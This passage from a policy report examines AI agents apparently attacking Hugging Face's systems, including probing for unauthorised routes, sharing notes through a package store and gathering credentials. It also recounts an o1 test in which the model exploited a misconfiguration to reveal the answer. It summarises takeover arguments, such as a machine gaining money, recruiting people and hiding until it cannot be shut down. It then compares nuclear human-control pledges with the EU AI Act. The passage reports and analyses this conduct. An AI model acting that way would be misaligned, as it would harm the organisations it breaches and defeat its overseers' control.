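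Training can change willingness without much change in ability. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist. OpenAI later found that the model probed its surroundings for unauthorised routes more and more often during one training run, and that training had rewarded some of this. The model had also trained while earlier agents were already using the package store as a message board. The increase in probing is better evidence of willingness than the model's 95 percent share of the agents involved, because that share would also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

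Ability and willingness are also hard to separate because an agent may attempt only what it expects to achieve. A newer model may attempt attacks more often than an older one because it finds more that could work, even if both are equally willing to take risks and break rules.

### From access to power

Hugging Face lost some private data, which is very far from humanity losing control of its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case that the first could lead to the second in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a machine can gain influence without a body or a weapon, because it can act through networks and people. A system with internet access can earn or steal money, rent computers and run more copies of itself. It can also pay or persuade people to do physical work, and they may not know that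 their employer is a machine. The system does not need to be connected to a missile or a laboratory if it can find someone who already has access.

They also argue that training a machine to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it persistent, whatever its designers intend. Their examples include a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The server it was supposed to attack had failed to start, so the task was impossible as designed. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start the server in a way that revealed the answer. The Hugging Face attack followed the same pattern on a much larger scale.

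The attack tested the part of their argument about networks much more than the part about people. The agents gained access to other companies and organised hundreds of copies of themselves, but they did not hire anyone, and the one plan METR describes to write to an outside researcher was vetoed. There is some evidence that machines can attract money. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a language model with a social media account, and its cryptocurrency holdings were later worth millions of dollars. However, a person had created the account and supervised it.

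Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more explicit about which systems would be dangerous. They would need three properties:

- *Advanced capability*, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*, meaning that it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
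- *Strategic awareness*, meaning that its model represents fairly accurately what it could gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly planned. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and passed on notes when their time ran out. Their hacking was very good, though the reports do not compare it with that of the best human teams. Their strategic awareness was patchy. They understood that credentials and control of computers would be useful for many purposes, but they were wrong about the scorer, and some wondered whether Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test, ran parts of it. Many of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so they were not simply trying to keep themselves running.

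Carlsmith broke the argument that a system with these properties could cause a catastrophe into six steps. He estimated the probability that each step would hold by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones did.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
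| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about the early steps, because OpenAI had commercial and scientific reasons to build persistent agents and failed to train them to stay within their limits. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, because the damage was tiny by comparison and people ended the attack by ordinary means.

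Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions those later steps in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). She accepts that intelligence helps in gaining power, but notes that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy also help, and that an AI system may have little of these. She sees no good reason to assume that greater intelligence must eventually outweigh all these other advantages. The cleverest people do not generally rule the rest, and elephants do not rule gnats despite being more intelligent. Humans dominate other animals largely because they inherit knowledge and cooperate in societies, and a single clever machine would not automatically be able to do the same.

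The attack weakens that last point, because OpenAI's agents built something like a small society in a few days, with shared knowledge and a division of labour, without needing anyone's trust. In other respects it supports Grace. The agents had no money, legal rights or human allies, and what they could do at Hugging Face depended on credentials that its staff could cancel. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more intelligent system to avoid this weakness by hiding until nobody could shut it down. The attack does not show whether a system could do this, because these agents made little effort to hide from people. When their access ended on 13 July, one of them decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

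## Laws that restrict the use and laws that restrict the model

A law against connecting AI agents to other companies' computers would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to make that connection. A law requiring developers to test their most capable models for hacking ability would not have affected Perimeter, which needed no model. Lawmakers therefore have to choose what to regulate, and their choice depends on where they think the danger lies.

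The view that what a machine controls matters more than its intelligence leads to *use-based rules*, which restrict what people may let any machine do. These rules can be less strict for simple tools than for systems that learn, if the simple tools are predictable. The fear that an intelligent system will gain control of more things leads to *model-based rules*, which set requirements for a capable model before anyone has decided what to use it for. The public commitments on nuclear launch are use-based, while the European Union's AI Act combines both kinds.

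### Pledges on nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is political and creates no legal duty. Neither government defined human control or agreed to inspections.

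The sentence comes from a paragraph about AI, but its wording would rule out a launch by a relay as well as one by a language model. It covers only the decision to launch, not the warning that leads to it.

The United States also has a policy in law that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The text is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a copy of part of the annual defence act. Those safeguards include checking messages from commanders, which partly addresses EFF's concern about faked launch orders. But Congress wrote "should not", and the section contains no penalty. It also applies only to AI, so replacing a launch crew with a timer would not conflict with its wording, although it would break other rules on nuclear weapons.

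The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that the Trump administration made a wider commitment in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions in all cases. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning systems. Under a 2012 Defense Department definition, operators are *in the loop* if a weapon needs them to select and authorise its targets, and *on the loop* if they can only intervene to stop it. The automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders rejected would have left them on the loop, since it would have launched unless they ordered it to stop.

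The broadest text is resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its first paragraph demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The next paragraph is narrower. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems that integrate AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", which a state could do without covering older automation. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, despite the word "demands".

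| Commitment | Legal force | What it covers | Simple automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, by its wording |
| US Section 1638, 2024 | Policy in a statute, without a penalty | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decisions | No |
| US report, May 2026 | Political statement | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, by its wording |
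| UN resolution, paragraph 1 | Recommendation | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| UN resolution, paragraph 2 | Recommendation | Those systems that integrate AI | No |

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against it. Yet seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have promised some form of human control in their own words. The Arms Control Association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea.

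These governments may prefer promises they can interpret themselves. Russia, for example, opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. The United States complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

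Governments made little further progress in 2026. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. In July, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle of human control. India told the UN in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

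Talks in November covered autonomous weapons in general. Around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Participants agreed only to hold further discussions within two years. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted that meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. No public treaty yet obliges any of these countries to keep a person involved in launch decisions.

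### The two classifications in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law with fines. Its use-based part starts with Article 5, which bans a few uses outright, such as some kinds of social scoring. Article 6 then classes other systems as high-risk by either of two routes:

- The system is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Lifts and medical devices are examples.
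- The system has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, assessing credit or keeping an electricity supply safe.

This classification does not depend on the model's size. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act therefore defines oversight of recruitment software more precisely than any of the pledges above define oversight of a nuclear launch.

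The model-based part concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 51, such a model poses *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

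training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

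A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools, so even this part of the Act takes some account of what a model is connected to. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

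| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

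The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's two start dates for rules on high-risk uses by 16 and 12 months. The Act's main duties for these uses do not apply yet, although most of its duties for powerful models do.

### Whether Perimeter or MCAS would count as AI

Both parts of the Act apply only to AI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. A system can qualify even if it does not keep learning after its release. Recital 12, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

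Perimeter's logic closely fits this exclusion because people wrote the whole rule. The equipment infers, in the everyday sense of the word, that an attack has happened from its sensor readings, but people decided in advance what it does next. An EU country could even build a version run by a language model without breaching the Act, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

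MCAS was civilian software, so the military exclusion would not apply, but it was not AI under this definition because Boeing's engineers had set in advance the sensor level that triggered it and how far it moved the stabilizer. A neural network trained to do the same job would have counted as AI, but the Act leaves airliners mainly to aviation law. Article 108 only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components.

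The boundary is less clear for larger sets of rules. In non-binding guidelines from 2025, the Commission lists early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, even though people wrote their rules. The same guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them by a fixed method. This boundary has little to do with how much harm a program could cause.

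Drawing a line somewhere makes sense, because without one the AI Act might cover thermostats and spreadsheets, and other laws already deal with dangerous machines of every kind. Aviation law applied to MCAS whatever technology it used, but it let Boeing give a false activation too low a hazard rating. The AI Act has a similar weakness. Article 6(3) lets a provider make the initial judgement that its system poses no significant risk despite having a use listed in Annex III, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons.

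The exclusion is harder to defend where no other safety law applies. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they claimed benefits. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Annex III lists decisions about public benefits, but a calculation this simple would probably not count as AI.

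### What each approach misses

A use-based rule classifies a system by what people intend it to do. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, for example in its instructions and advertising. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, which is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse, but a system that nobody has classed as high-risk can still gain unplanned access.

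A rule that applies to the model can address this danger earlier. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act includes cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks that developers should assess. But Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so the Act might not have covered it. Developers' duties for such risks need to begin before release.

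Model-based rules have the opposite gap. The light sensor and relay took no computation to train, so no training-compute threshold would cover them. A model's classification also stays the same wherever people install it, although OpenAI's tests after the attack suggest that the model's instructions and supporting software matter a great deal.

Training computation is also an imperfect measure of ability. If better methods divided the computation needed for a given ability by three each year, then in three years a model as able as one at today's threshold would need only about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, far below that threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but only after it notices the problem.

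The number of users is another convenient measure that can miss small systems with great authority. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe a new American law that requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, and they warn that some of the most consequential systems might have far fewer. Perimeter's bunker, for example, had three duty officers, according to David Hoffman.

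The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons avoids this problem because it applies to any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than manual control, so a commander may assess the situation and release a weapon that then operates by itself. Officials can waive the usual review for an urgent military need, though they must now tell Congress within 30 days.

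### Combining the rules

The invented figures from the start of the report show why one kind of rule may not be enough. Each year, the relay had a 1 in 200 chance of a wrong launch, and the adviser that could escape the locked room had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. In a country with both machines, the total risk is about 6 in 1,000 a year. If a use-based rule removed 99 percent of the relay's risk and a model-based rule removed 99 percent of the adviser's, adopting only one rule would leave the other machine's risk unchanged.

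| Rules in force | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 1 in 170 |
| Use-based rule only | About 1 in 950 |
| Model-based rule only | About 1 in 200 |
| Both | About 1 in 17,000 |

Once a rule has dealt with the danger it targets, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other machine, so tightening that rule achieves very little. The ranking of the single rules depends entirely on the invented figures. The example also assumes that each rule affects only one machine, but a rule restricting use might also help against a capable model by giving it fewer connections to exploit.

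Combining the rules costs more. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of extra work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, which together add 5 to 9 percent to the price. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate, and the final law differs from the proposal. The costs can be worth paying for a system that controls an electricity grid, but if the same duties covered every office program that follows fixed rules, much of the money would go on programs that could hardly hurt anyone. A better rule for simple tools would depend on how serious and irreversible their actions are, and would exempt most of them.

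EFF wants governments to regulate how AI is used and objects to any restriction on the technology itself. It criticises a report commissioned by the US State Department for proposing criminal penalties for publishing how AI models work. EFF argues that openness makes tampering easier to notice. This is a good objection to enforced secrecy, but developers can test a model for dangerous abilities without keeping its design secret.

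Verification is the more serious obstacle for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. An inspector could visit a command post and see an officer at a console, but the software might change the next day, and few governments would let a rival examine it closely. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that states do not agree on what terms such as "human control" mean, so inspectors would not know exactly what to check.

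Large training runs are easier to detect than automatic launch systems. To reach the AI Act's threshold in about a month, a developer would need 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A data centre of that size uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. The relays and timer of an automatic launch system could fit in a cabinet. A treaty that covered only large models would therefore be easier to verify, but it would miss the simplest way to automate a nuclear war.

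Because such agreements are hard to verify, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states limit themselves. A country has reason to do this even if its rivals do nothing, because keeping well-informed officers in its launch decisions makes it less likely to start a war by mistake. But a government that fears a decapitating strike may worry more about human delay than about a mistaken launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and give Perimeter as a precedent.
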